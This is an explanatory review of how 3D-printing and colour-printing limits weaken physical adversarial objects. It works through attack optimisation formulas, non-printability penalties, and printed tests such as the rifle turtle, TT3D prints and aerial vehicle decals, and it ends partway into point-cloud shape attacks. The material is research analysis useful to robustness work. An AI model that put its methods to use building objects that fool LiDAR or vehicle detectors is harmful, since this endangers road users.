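# Manufacturability of adversarial 3D objects: how printing constraints limit physical adversarial examples

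## From computer model to printed object

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong answer. The first ones were digital images. In 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues changed photographs too slightly for a person to notice, and image classifiers mislabelled the results. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues found in 2017 that adversarial examples can also work outside the computer. An adversarial object is a physical thing whose shape or colour acts as an adversarial example when a sensor records it. The sensor may be a camera, a scanner or a LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses and is common on self-driving cars. Such an object begins as a computed shape, so an obvious way to make it is with a 3D printer, which builds solids layer by layer from a file.

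The data that reach the model then differ from what the computer designed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, a survey of more than 100 studies, put the difference into a formula. In the digital case the attacker takes an ordinary input $x$, adds a small perturbation $\delta$, and feeds $x + \delta$ to the model. In the physical case the model receives

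$$x_{adv} = x + R(M(\delta), c)$$

where $M$ stands for manufacturing, $R$ for the sensor's recording of the result, and $c$ for the conditions at that moment, such as light, weather, distance and viewing angle. The attacker chooses $\delta$, but the model gets only what $M$ and $R$ leave of it. Many of the survey's examples are flat patterns, where $M$ means ink on paper or cloth and the main loss is fine detail. A printed solid can lose more, since it also has to hold itself up while it is half finished.

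### How an attack changes a shape

Most 3D software stores an object as a mesh, a surface made of corner points (vertices) joined into triangles (faces). The simplest mesh that encloses a volume is a tetrahedron. Its vertices might be A = (0, 0, 0), B = (1, 0, 0), C = (0, 1, 0) and D = (0, 0, 1), with faces ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD. Each of the six edges belongs to exactly two faces, so the mesh is watertight, meaning its surface has no holes. Deleting BCD leaves three edges with only one face each, and the surface no longer encloses a volume, even though all four vertices are still in the file.

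A point cloud is a set of 3D coordinates on an object's surface, such as a scanner or LiDAR records. For the same tetrahedron it might contain (0.2, 0.2, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.3), (0, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), one point from each face, and a second scan would give four other points. The list has no triangles and no information about which points are neighbours or which side is solid, so someone has to rebuild a surface from the points before a printer can make the object.

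To find a harmful change, the attacker defines a loss, a number that falls as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes with each coordinate of each vertex. The attacker moves all the vertices a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. An attack that uses full knowledge of the target model, including its gradients, is called a white-box attack.

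Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, apply this to models that find cars in LiDAR data. Their object starts as a sphere of 162 vertices and 320 triangles inside a recorded scene. The program works out where each laser ray would hit the triangles, adds those hits to the scene's point cloud, and passes the cloud to the detector. The loss measures how confidently the detector still finds a car that is really there. Each vertex $i$ has a displacement $\Delta v_i$ that starts at zero, and every step updates it by

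$$\Delta v_i \leftarrow \Delta v_i - \epsilon \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $\epsilon$ the step size. Dividing by the length of $g$ keeps the steps equally long however steep the loss is.

Attacks on point clouds can move points one by one, but the points then tend to drift off the surface. Tang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack*, avoid this by putting a coarse cage around the object and moving only the cage's vertices. Each point is a fixed weighted average of those vertices, so the shape bends smoothly as they move. For colour, the attacker adjusts the red, green and blue values of the surface, and a rendered picture replaces the laser hits. Attacks meant for the physical world often average the gradient over many simulated viewpoints, lighting conditions and errors, a technique called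 expectation over transformation.

Nothing so far ensures that a printer can make the result. Cheng and colleagues define printability as a yes-or-no condition on the mesh, but they note that it is hard to compute directly and penalize rough surfaces instead. Smoothness is an imperfect proxy for printability. A mushroom is smooth but has a severe overhang under its cap, and a smooth sheet can be too thin for any nozzle to print.

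### From the file to the print and back to data

The optimised file often needs repair before printing. When vertices move independently, some triangles can pass through others (self-intersection), and a surface rebuilt from points can have holes. Sometimes the starting shape is already faulty. ShapeNetCore is part of a collection that point-cloud researchers often use for test objects. Zhou and Jacobson (2016), in *Thingi10K*, sampled 2,000 ShapeNetCore models and found none that was a single closed piece in which every edge joined exactly two faces.

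Software for repairing 3D models can leave defects in place or introduce new ones. In *Formalizing Linear Motion G-code for Invariant Checking and Differential Testing*, He, Nandi and Pai (2025) collected 50 models that users had reported as failing. Of these, 33 were not watertight, 12 had features too small to print, and 5 had triangles facing the wrong way, which swaps inside and outside. They tried two popular repair tools on the 37 models for which nobody had suggested a fix. MeshLab fully fixed 2, left 29 as faulty as before and introduced new defects in 4. Meshmixer fixed 3, left 17 as faulty as before and introduced new defects in 11. These models were selected as hard cases, so we can infer little from these rates about ordinary files. For an adversarial shape, the kind of damage is more worrying than the rates. MeshLab filled in holes that belonged to one design, and Meshmixer tended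 to delete fine features from valid models. If an attack depends on such features, repair can remove it without any warning.

Next, a program called a slicer cuts the mesh into horizontal layers. A model of height $H$ with layer height $h$ gives $\lceil H/h \rceil$ layers, so a 10 cm object at 0.2 mm per layer has 500. For each layer, the slicer plans the nozzle's path and writes it as G-code, a list of commands that move the nozzle to a coordinate and push out a set amount of plastic on the way. Details narrower than a line of plastic can be lost at this step. In several of the small-feature models that He and colleagues examined, the slicer handled the faults in the mesh but still dropped the fine parts. Mesh tools do not usually check for this, because whether a feature is too small depends on the nozzle and the settings, which are not in the mesh. Even with matching settings, two common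 slicers produced similar G-code for only 12 of 52 troublesome models, so two laboratories using different slicers may well print different objects from the same file.

As the printer follows the commands, heat, gravity and shrinkage introduce errors that are not in the G-code. Where the shape would sag, the slicer adds temporary columns called supports. Breaking off or dissolving these after printing can leave rough patches and snap thin parts.

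Finally, a sensor records the object, and the recorded points will differ from those the attacker optimised. A digital experiment gives some idea of how much this alone can weaken an attack. Tang and colleagues left the shapes unchanged but randomly removed 500 points from each cloud of 1,024 before giving it to PointNet, a widely used point-cloud classifier. With each altered cloud counted as one trial, the success rate of an older attack that moves individual points fell from 100% to 55%, while that of the cage-based attack fell from 100% to 85%.

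### Printing constraints

Printability means whether a given printer can make a shape, and how closely the print matches the file. The usual starting figures come from filament printers, which melt a plastic thread and lay it down in lines (fused deposition modelling, or FDM). *Evaluating the printability of stl files with ML* (Henn, Hauptmannl and Gardi, 2025) describes most of the limits below. The build volume is a rough figure for desktop machines.

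| Constraint | Typical figure for a filament printer | What happens outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Watertightness | No open edges | The slicer confuses inside and outside, fills gaps or drops parts |
| Wall and feature size | About 0.4 mm, the width of a common nozzle | The slicer skips the feature or prints it too thick |
| Layer height | About 0.2 mm | Gentle slopes turn into visible steps |
| Overhang | About 45° from the vertical | The underside sags, or the part needs supports |
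| Supports | Depends on shape and orientation | Extra plastic and time, and marks after removal |
| Warping | No fixed limit; worst on large flat parts | Cooling layers contract and bend the part upwards |
| Contact with the print bed | No fixed limit; worst on tall parts with a small base | The part comes loose or tips over |
| Build volume | Roughly 20 to 30 cm a side | The maker shrinks the object or prints it in pieces |
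| Colours | One for each loaded spool | The printer cannot reproduce shades and gradients |

An overhang is a downward-facing surface with too little material beneath it to print without supports. The 45° rule follows from the size of the printed lines. At 45° with 0.2 mm layers, each layer extends 0.2 mm past the one below. That is half the width of a 0.4 mm line, so the other half is supported. At 70°, each layer extends about 0.55 mm, and the outermost line has nothing beneath it. Despite the rule, a horizontal span can print well if both ends rest on finished material, which users call bridging. Conversely, a base that looks flat becomes an overhang if it tilts away from the print bed by more than one layer height.

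In *From Prompts to Printable Models*, Wu, Li and Dai (2026) turn the rule into a calculation on the mesh. A triangle counts as risky if its outward direction points more than 45° below the horizontal. The program follows a line straight down from the middle of each risky triangle until it meets the print bed or another part of the object, and uses the space along the way to estimate the support needed. On 50 models, the estimates had a correlation above 0.85 with those of a commercial slicer, though they are better for ranking shapes than for predicting grams of plastic. For 100 text prompts, objects from TRELLIS, a generator not designed with printing in mind, needed supports averaging about 1.25 times their own volume. Retraining the generator to prefer shapes that need less support reduced the average to 0.59 times their volume.

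All of this depends on the object's orientation during printing. Turning it over can remove an overhang or move the support marks to another side. For an adversarial object, orientation therefore determines which part of the computed surface gets damaged.

Small features also have larger errors relative to their size. *Translating in silico micro-computed tomography bone scans*, a 2026 study of printed bone models, cites older measurements in which filament prints were off by 1.25% on average for structures above 10 mm, 14.52% below 10 mm and 17.92% below 4 mm. The study notes that printers have improved since, so newer machines should be more accurate. Still, the measurements show that shrinking an object to fit the build volume can increase its relative error. A 12 mm bump scaled down to a quarter of its size is 3 mm across, and at the old error rate it would be off by about half a millimetre.

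### Filament, resin and material jetting

Resin printers harden a liquid with light, one layer at a time. According to *Advances in 4D-Printed Shape Memory Polymers*, a 2026 review, stereolithography (SLA), the best-known form, resolves details of some tens of micrometres, while filament layers are tens to hundreds of micrometres thick. The resin shrinks as it hardens, and the finished part tends to be brittle. Resin prints also need supports under overhangs.

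Resin printers can differ in accuracy. In 2025 *The Impact of Three-Dimensional Printer Technology* compared dental models from three resin printers by measuring how far the implants sat from their intended positions. The average was 0.26 mm on an SLA printer and 0.07 and 0.12 mm on two printers that use a related technology, digital light processing (DLP). A paper that reports only "a resin printer" therefore omits information relevant to how accurate its printed objects are.

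Material jetting works more like an inkjet printer. *Does Printing Orientation Matter in PolyJet 3D Printed Teeth for Endodontics?* describes the PolyJet process, in which nozzles deposit liquid resin and ultraviolet light cures each layer immediately. Full-colour machines combine resins of several colours within a layer, so the colour can change from point to point across a surface. This makes them the natural choice for attacks that depend on colour, for which a filament printer with a few spools is of little use. They still produce a narrower range of colours than a screen, and an optimiser that does not account for the printer can produce a design with colours that the machine cannot print.

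*HR-pQCT and 3D Printing for Forensic and Orthopaedic Analysis* (2025) compared the shapes of printed bone models with their digital originals. The SLA and PolyJet prints had small, even deviations, while the filament prints had distinct patches of extra and missing material. Such patches are probably worse for an adversarial shape because they add bumps and hollows that the optimisation did not account for, whereas a slight, even swelling leaves the local form mostly intact.

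### Predicting whether a print will fail

Henn and colleagues cite a study in which 33% of prints by untrained users failed, compared with 6% for users who had read guidance first. They tried to build some of that knowledge into software by training PointNet, the same kind of network that the point-cloud attacks target, to recognise four problems: severe overhangs, poor bed contact, warping and fragile sections. They labelled the dataset of about 150 models using their own judgement rather than test prints. In a small survey, three experienced users agreed on the main problem in three of five models. Both versions of the network found several faults in a model that all three users considered fine. At this stage, such a predictor can serve as an extra check on a file, but a paper could not use it as proof that an object will print.

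An object's shape is only one reason a print can fail. *Programming Manufacturing Robots with Imperfect AI* (2026) cites earlier research in which defects depended more on the nozzle's path than on anything else. Its authors also know of no widely accepted measure of print quality, so each research group can decide for itself what a good print is.

### Four questions about success

A claim that an adversarial object "is printable" or "works in the physical world" can refer to any of four things:

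1. Does the file pass a printability check?
2. Does the print come out?
3. Does the print match the file?
4. Does the printed object still fool the model?

A model can pass one of these checks and fail the next, and failing one is sometimes harmless. Zhou and Jacobson analysed 10,000 models from designs that a sharing site for 3D-printing enthusiasts had featured, partly for being easy to make, and found that 45% had self-intersections. A strict check for these would reject nearly half of a collection that people do print. Conversely, a slicer can drop a thin wall from a mesh that is a valid solid.

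*Task-Driven 3D Printability Assistance via Geometry- and Knowledge-Grounded LLM Reasoning* (Du, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) reports separate success rates for the stages of ordinary printing. The software it describes checks a file for holes and other faults, then uses a language model to recommend a material, an orientation and settings. Each trial tested one recommendation for one shape with one intended use, such as a part that must stay rigid in a hot car. Of 24 trials with the full system, 18 (75%) produced a sound print, and 16 of those 18 also passed a test of the intended use. The success rate for intended use is therefore 88.9% if failed prints are excluded and 66.7% if they are counted. These rates are imprecise because there were so few trials, and the 95% interval around the 75% runs from roughly 55% to 88%.

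After the six failures, the researchers fed the outcomes back to the system and let it choose again, and all six prints succeeded. The shapes were printable, but the system's first recommendations were wrong, so one failed print is weak evidence that an adversarial shape is impossible to make.

Checking that the print matches the file requires a measurement, for instance a scan laid over the original mesh. A printed-object test, which uses data that a real scanner, LiDAR or camera records from the object, shows whether it fools the model. Some papers instead run a resampled-mesh test, which draws new points from the surface of the digital mesh, and call the result "pseudo physical". This tests whether the attack survives a new set of points but leaves out the effects of the slicer, plastic, supports and sensor.

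Papers tend to report less detail as experiments get closer to the real object. Tang and colleagues list success rates to two decimal places for digital attacks on six classifiers, with 100% for their own method against PointNet. Their physical test covered the whole chain: they rebuilt meshes from the altered points, printed them, scanned the prints and gave the new points to the model. They report that "some samples" fooled it, but not how many they printed. Cheng and colleagues printed an object and tried it on a real LiDAR system, but left physical trials out of their formal protocol because of the cost, the complexity and the lack of a standard. They also define "attack success rate" as the relative drop in the detector's average precision, whereas the term normally means the share of trials in which the model is fooled.

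A count of the trials that fooled a classifier needs to be compared with results for an unaltered copy of the original shape, made with the same printer and scanner. Printing and scanning distort unaltered objects too, so the classifier may misread even that copy. Unless it classifies the copy correctly, its error on the adversarial print may come more from the printer than from the attack.

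## Colour limits in printed turtles, baseballs and decals

If an attacker changes only an object's surface colour, overhangs and thin walls cause no more trouble than they do in the ordinary model, and the main remaining constraint is whether the printer can produce the colours. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, first posted in 2017, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) printed a turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle and a baseball that it labelled as an espresso. They describe these as the first physical adversarial objects in 3D. The classifier was InceptionV3, a standard Google model of the time, which correctly labelled 78.0% of test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.

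### Optimising for many views at once

An ordinary adversarial image can fail after a small movement. labsix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), a post by the same researchers, shows InceptionV3 labelling an altered photograph of a cat as guacamole, then labelling it correctly once the photograph is rotated slightly. The viewing angle changes much more when a camera moves around a printed object.

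Expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues introduced, puts the movement into the optimisation. The attacker looks for the texture $x'$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P(y_{adv} \mid t(x')) - \lambda \, \lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x)) \rVert_2\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the original texture, a flat image that software wraps around the model. $T$ is a distribution of simulated conditions. Each condition $t$ sets a pose, distance, background and so on, and $t(x')$ is the picture a camera would take under it. The first term is the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's chosen class, $y_{adv}$. The second is a penalty for visible change, measured in LAB, a colour space where distances roughly match the differences people see. The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily this penalty counts.

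Because the average is taken over logarithms, a single bad view lowers it sharply. Suppose one texture gives the target class a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the back, while another gives it 0.6 from both sides. The average logarithm is about −2.3 for the first and −0.5 for the second, so the second scores higher, although it never reaches the 0.99 that the first gets from the front. Some later attacks search for the worst conditions instead of averaging over all of them.

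The average covers every possible rotation, so the program cannot compute it exactly. Instead, at each step it renders a batch of 40 views, at least 8 of them new, and uses their mean. In a fixed pose, each pixel of the picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the whole picture is $Mx' + b$, where $x'$ is the texture. A renderer already calculates which part of the texture lands on which pixel, and this gives $M$. The program can then use $M$ to compute the gradient with respect to the texture.

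The researchers used a shorter list of variations for simulated objects than for objects they planned to print. Colour values run from 0 to 1, and distances are in the renderer's units.

| Variation | Range | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Any | Simulated and printed |
| Camera distance | 2.5 to 3.0 | Simulated and printed |
| Horizontal and vertical shift | −0.05 to 0.05 | Simulated and printed |
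| Background colour | 0.1 to 1.0 in each channel | Simulated and printed |
| Brightness, added | −0.15 to 0.15 | Printed |
| Brightness, multiplied | 0.5 to 2.0 | Printed |
| Error in each colour channel, added | −0.15 to 0.15 | Printed |
| Error in each colour channel, multiplied | 0.7 to 1.3 | Printed |
| Camera noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.1 | Printed |

The two rows on colour channels model the printer's colour errors. Red, green and blue each have a separate error, so the hue can change as well as the brightness. If the multiplication is applied before the addition, a red value of 0.6 can become anything from 0.27 to 0.93. A texture that still works across that range does not depend on an exact shade of red.

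The simulated colour error is a crude model of a colour printer. A real printer might reproduce greys well and strong greens badly, but the simulated error ignores such differences. Athalye and colleagues kept the model loose because the colours of their full-colour prints varied from one print to the next, so a precise correction for one print could have been wrong for another. This makes the pattern more visible, because in general a texture must differ more from the original to work under more conditions. They expected that a better printer, or a model of the printer's actual colour range, would have allowed a smaller change.

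### The turtle and the baseball

The larger test was entirely simulated. Athalye and colleagues took ten 3D models, including a barrel, a dog, a sofa and a taxi, and computed a texture for each of 20 random target classes per model. They rendered 100 random views of each of the 200 resulting objects and counted a view as a success only if the classifier gave the target class. The mean success rate was 83.4%, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points between objects and a long tail of much lower rates. The same method reached 96.4% on flat images, which can move in fewer ways.

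InceptionV3 classified unaltered versions of the simulated objects correctly in only 68.8% of views. Its errors would have inflated the attack's success rate if any wrong label had counted. They hardly affect the success rate for a chosen target label, because InceptionV3 gave the unaltered objects that label in only 0.01% of views.

For the printed-object test, the researchers walked around each print and took 100 photographs from different positions.

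| Printed object | Target class | Classified as target | Other wrong class | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

When both objects were printed without the adversarial texture, the classifier identified them correctly every time, so poor printing alone cannot explain the errors.

The gap between the two objects is too large to be explained by chance in 100 photographs. Treating each photograph as an independent trial gives 95% intervals of roughly 73% to 88% for the turtle and 49% to 68% for the baseball. The scoring method does not explain the gap either. It counted any of ImageNet's five turtle classes as correct, which should have made the turtle harder to misclassify, but the turtle still got a correct label less often than the baseball.

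When the baseball was not classified as "espresso", it was often classified as something related, "coffee" or "bakery", just as the turtle's second most common label after "rifle" was "revolver". The two objects differ in shape, original colours, target class and individual print, and with only one of each, the effects of these differences can't be separated. The baseball may simply be a weak example. In simulation, a rate of 59% would be only about one standard deviation below the mean, so many of the 200 textures did no better. The paper doesn't report simulated rates for these two textures, so how much printing reduced their success rates is unknown.

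In the paper's photographs, InceptionV3 failed to classify the turtle as a rifle 18% of the time and the baseball as an espresso 41% of the time. labsix's announcement overstated these results, claiming that the turtle was classified as a rifle "at every viewpoint" and the baseball as an espresso "at every angle". Tests of two objects on one classifier from 2015 are enough to show that such objects can exist, but they are much weaker evidence of how often an attacker would succeed with another object or a current model.

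### Penalising colours the printer cannot make

An attacker can steer a texture away from colours that will print inaccurately, instead of making it tolerate wrong colours. Mahmood Sharif and colleagues did this in 2016 with patterned eyeglass frames, printed on paper, that misled face-recognition models. They found that changing each pixel of a face on screen by an average of 1.7 on a scale of 0 to 255 was enough to fool a model, but printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, which would obscure such a small change.

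Their non-printability score for a pixel with colour $\hat{p}$ is

$$\mathrm{NPS}(\hat{p}) = \prod_{p \in P} |\hat{p} - p|$$

where $P$ is a set of colours the printer can make and $|\hat{p} - p|$ is the distance between two colours. The score of a pattern is the sum over its pixels. Because the distances are multiplied, matching any one printable colour brings the score to zero.

Suppose a printer can make only black (0, 0, 0), white (1, 1, 1) and a dull red (0.7, 0.2, 0.2):

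| Requested colour | Distance to black | Distance to white | Distance to dull red | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull red (0.7, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.75 | 1.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly brighter red (0.75, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.80 | 1.16 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Pure red (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Pure green (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1.41 | 1.08 | 1.53 |

The attacker multiplies this score by a fixed weight and adds it to the loss, along with a second penalty on abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels. The optimisation then favours printable colours, but it can still produce an unprintable one if that improves the attack enough to outweigh the penalty.

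To find $P$, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette covering a fifth of the colours a screen can show, photographed it, and reduced the more than 10,000 resulting colours to 30. The score is therefore a product of 30 distances. No colour is further than 0.87 from a medium grey, so that grey's score could not exceed $0.87^{30}$, or about 0.015, even if the printer could make nothing close to it. As a result, the penalty falls mostly on colours near the edges of the range and barely affects those in the middle.

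A printer may also reproduce a printable colour inaccurately, which the score does not address. The team therefore mapped requested colours to printed ones and, for each colour they wanted on paper, requested the one that printed closest to it. Three of the researchers then wore the frames, and each tried to be recognised as someone else by two models. Four of the six attempts worked in at least 87% of the photographs and the other two in about 16%. These tests combined the score, the map and the smoothing, so they do not isolate the score's contribution.

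Athalye and colleagues contrast this map with their own approach, which builds in tolerance for random error. A map works if the printer's errors are the same in every print, while their approach also covers errors that vary between prints. An attacker can use both, since they address different parts of the error.

Ten years later, researchers still use the score but have mostly not measured its effect. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, included it with a fixed weight of 0.01 in an attack on a model that finds vehicles in aerial photographs. They varied the weight of the smoothing penalty but not this one, and they acknowledge that their experiments do not show how the two interact. Other researchers have returned to the colour map. *TRAP* (2026), an attack on models that control robots, uses a small neural network that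 learns the printer's and camera's colour errors from a photograph of a printed board of reference colours. The optimiser can then work with colours close to those the camera will record.

### Twenty colour prints filmed from all sides

The turtle's texture was computed for one classifier. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) designed TT3D to make objects that would also produce the chosen label in models the attacker had not used. Their paper, *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*, appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2024.

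TT3D reconstructs an object's shape and colour from photographs using a neural radiance field, which combines a small network with a 3D grid of learned numbers. The attack adjusts the grid and the network instead of setting each vertex's colour separately, so colours tend to change in coherent patterns. It also moves the vertices slightly. Penalties keep them near their starting positions, and a Laplacian loss keeps neighbouring vertices together and discourages self-intersections.

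In simulation, TT3D's indirect route fooled classifiers it was not optimised against far more often than setting vertex colours directly did. Huang and colleagues rendered 100 views of each of 100 objects and counted a view as a success if the model gave the target label. Setting vertex colours directly succeeded in 99.90% of views against ResNet-101, the classifier whose gradients they used, but in at most 8.73% against ten other classifiers. TT3D succeeded in 88.98% of views against ResNet-101 and in 51.54% to 89.14% against the others.

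TT3D's success depended mostly on colour. When it changed the colours without moving the vertices, it succeeded in 91.60% of views against ResNet-101, slightly more than when it also moved them. The shape changes mainly helped against other classifiers, for instance raising the success rate on DenseNet-121 from 72.96% to 89.14%. Changing only the shape, while keeping the object natural-looking, hardly ever produced the chosen label. The results from TT3D's prints are therefore mostly evidence about colour, even though the printed shapes differ slightly from the originals.

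Rendering the objects in different software weakened the attack. Against ResNet-101, success fell from 88.98% to 83.88% in Blender and to 60.74% in MeshLab. The 28-point drop in MeshLab is substantial given that no printer or camera was yet involved, though Huang and colleagues see no significant loss of performance.

For the physical test, the researchers first had to turn the colours stored in the network back into an ordinary texture image. They then printed 20 objects on a J850 Digital Anatomy, a material-jetting printer with a wide choice of colours and materials. Ten objects targeted ResNet-101 and ten targeted DenseNet-121. The researchers filmed each one with a smartphone against three backgrounds, circling it for about 20 seconds with the bottom out of view. They kept 200 frames and counted each as one trial.

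| Classifier | Simulated views | Background 1 | Background 2 | Background 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 88.98% | 81.30% | 76.45% | 91.55% |
| DenseNet-121 | 96.74% | 79.30% | 83.25% | 84.50% |

The printed objects averaged about 83% success against ResNet-101 and 82% against DenseNet-121, which is 6 and 14 points below the simulated rates. Printing and filming appear to lower the success rate less than switching to MeshLab does, but the comparison is loose because the simulated rates cover 100 objects and the printed rates only ten per classifier. Huang and colleagues also do not explain how they picked the printed objects. If they chose textures that already did well in simulation, the true loss is larger.

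The table's 12,000 frames make the percentages look more precise than they are, because neighbouring frames are less than two degrees apart and show nearly the same picture. The evidence is limited because each row covers only ten objects, so a single object that fails completely lowers the average by 10 points. The paper gives no rates for individual objects. It also gives no results for unaltered prints, though this matters less when only the chosen label counts as a success.

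The prints were much less consistent against classifiers that were not used in the optimisation. Those made with ResNet-101 worked about as well on the larger ResNet-152 as they did in simulation, with an average success rate of 78% over the three backgrounds. On VGG-16, an older design, the rate fell from 58% in simulation to about 27% in print. Changing only the background could double the rate, as with ResNet-50, which gave the target label in 42% of frames against one background and 85% against another.

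### Decals in measured inks

The turtle and TT3D experiments don't show how much a printer's limited range of colours weakens an attack, because the researchers didn't compare textures with and without that limit. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) makes that comparison for decals on vehicles seen from above. Decals are flat, so the study provides evidence about colour but not about shape. Its measurements are specific to one printer and one material, so a full-colour 3D print would have to be measured separately.

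The researchers printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and compared the scanned colours with the ones they had requested. The median difference was 14.4 on a standard scale where a difference of about 1 is just noticeable. The printed colours were also much duller, with average chroma (colour strength) falling 46%, from 60.1 to 32.7.

They then reduced the measured colours to a palette of eight inks and built it into the optimisation. At each step, the program replaces the decal's colours with the nearest inks before it pastes the decal into a simulated aerial image. It also varies the lighting and the way the material and inks reflect it, so the decal has to survive random printing and viewing errors as well. A further penalty pulls each requested colour towards the palette. Apart from a constant factor, it is

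$$-\beta \log \sum_k \exp(-d_k / \beta)$$

where $d_k$ is the perceived difference from ink $k$ and $\beta$ is 0.25. With differences of 2, 3 and 20, the formula gives 1.995, almost exactly the distance to the nearest ink. The second ink has a slight influence and the third has none. A medium grey far from every ink would get a high penalty here, while the multiplied distances of the older score would let it through.

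Shrestha and colleagues describe the older non-printability score as relying on a fixed reference palette, and they believe they are the first to measure a specific printer's colours and impose them during optimisation. That is a little unfair to Sharif and colleagues, who photographed a palette from their own printer. The new method is stricter because it replaces colours with the nearest ink at every step, whereas a penalty only discourages unprintable colours.

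To isolate the effect of the inks, the team made pairs of decals with 17 identical settings. One decal in each pair used an evenly spaced set of screen colours and the other used the measured inks. The team repeated the optimisation from three random starting points and tested the decals on simulated images of three vehicles not used in the optimisation. Each trial is a view in which the model detects the vehicle without the decal, and it succeeds if the model no longer detects the vehicle with the decal on. As a control, the team applied an ordinary, unoptimised design of the same size. The table gives average success rates for models on which the two sets of colours gave clearly different results.

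| Model | Task | Ordinary design | Screen colours | Measured inks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | Segmentation | 0.173 | 0.655 | 0.775 |
| SegFormer-B0 | Segmentation | 0.001 | 0.106 | 0.147 |
| SegFormer-B2 | Segmentation | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| CLIPSeg, asked for "a car" | Segmentation from text | 0.326 | 0.553 | 0.434 |
| FCOS | Detection | 0.049 | 0.066 | 0.056 |
| YOLOv8n | Detection | 0.037 | 0.062 | 0.044 |

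Limiting the colours made the attack more effective against three ordinary segmentation models, which label every pixel. It made the attack less effective against CLIPSeg, a segmentation model that takes its class from a text prompt, and against two detectors, which draw boxes around objects. For four other models, the results with and without the limit overlapped across runs, and for a fifth, Faster R-CNN, the difference was too small to rely on. The largest figures need some care because DeepLabv3-R101 found the vehicle in only 27% of the test views before the attack, and its rates apply only to those views.

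Restricting the optimiser to measured inks could help because neither palette contains the other, so the inks offer some colours that the screen palette lacks. The researchers suspected that duller or fewer colours kept the optimiser away from fine patterns that a distant camera would blur, but this explanation failed when they tested it on SegFormer-B0 with 11 further decals. With eight inks, nearly doubling the colour strength barely changed the result, from 0.151 to 0.142, and going from 3 inks to 32 produced no trend. When they kept the number, lightness and intended strength of the inks but drew new hues at random, three palettes scored 0.035, 0.113 and 0.136. The particular hues a printer makes therefore seem to matter more than how many there are or how vivid they are, though each palette had only one run and nobody yet knows why some hues work better.

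The study also compared an unrestricted decal with one that had to be smooth, use only the palette, avoid detail too fine for the camera and stay close to an ordinary design. On SegFormer-B0, these restrictions together cut an already low success rate from 0.042 to 0.001. Limiting the inks alone had weakened the attack only slightly, or even strengthened it.

### A printed test too small to settle the question

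Shrestha and colleagues printed the measured-ink decal at small scale and stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles. They took 24 pairs of photographs, one with the decal and one without in each pair, and ran RetinaNet, a detector they had used in the optimisation, on them. In 21 pairs, the camera's distance, adjusted for scale, was within the range used in the simulation. RetinaNet detected the vehicle in every photograph from those 21 pairs, with or without the decal.

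No successes in 21 trials does not mean a success rate of zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of 21 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{21}$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the upper bound:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/21} \approx 0.133$$

Any success rate above 13.3% would have produced at least one success in 21 attempts more than 95% of the time. The researchers give the corresponding simulated rate as 12.1%, below this bound. If the decal worked as well in print as in simulation, 21 straight failures would still happen with probability $0.879^{21}$, or about 7%. That is unlikely but can't be ruled out, so they conclude that the sample is too small to show whether there is a gap between print and simulation.

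The real uncertainty is probably greater. The calculation treats the photographs as 21 independent trials, but they come from only seven camera positions, which the researchers treat as the independent units elsewhere in their analysis. With seven trials, the bound would be about 0.35. The researchers also excluded three pairs because they were taken from too close, not because of their outcomes. Two of these pairs were usable, and one was the session's only success. Including those two would have given one success in 23 trials and a bound of about 0.19.

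It is also hard to tell how much of the 0.121 is due to the adversarial pattern, since the paper has no table that breaks the figure down. Over all simulated views, the adversarial decal's success rate against RetinaNet was 0.051 and the ordinary design's was 0.034, so most of the effect came from having any decal at all. The photographs compare the adversarial decal only with a bare vehicle. Even a larger sample would need prints of the ordinary design to separate the pattern's effect from the effect of having a decal.

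RetinaNet's confidence fell by 0.024 on average, but by only 0.003 when one camera position is excluded. The models for which the measured inks had helped most in simulation were not tested in print. The segmentation was accurate enough to attack in only 5 of the 24 photographs without a decal, perhaps because a die-cast toy looks too different from the vehicles the model was trained on.

Other evidence does point to a gap between simulation and print. In Woo and Lee's outdoor tests, the layout that had reduced the detector's scores most in simulation, by 85.51% on average, was not the most effective in print. A design chosen by its simulated score may therefore not be the best one once printed. For their own decal, Shrestha and colleagues estimate that distinguishing a success rate of 0.121 from zero would take on the order of 100 usable pairs of photographs, all with the same camera geometry.

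## Printed shapes designed as point clouds and as meshes

Colour does not affect a model that receives only an object's 3D coordinates, so an attacker has to change the shape. The first such attacks, from 2019, moved individual points in a point cloud. On a computer, this almost always succeeds. *Topo-ADV* (2026), an attack on point clouds, reports a 100% success rate against PointNet and against DGCNN, a classifier that links each point to its neighbours, even on point clouds from scans of real objects.

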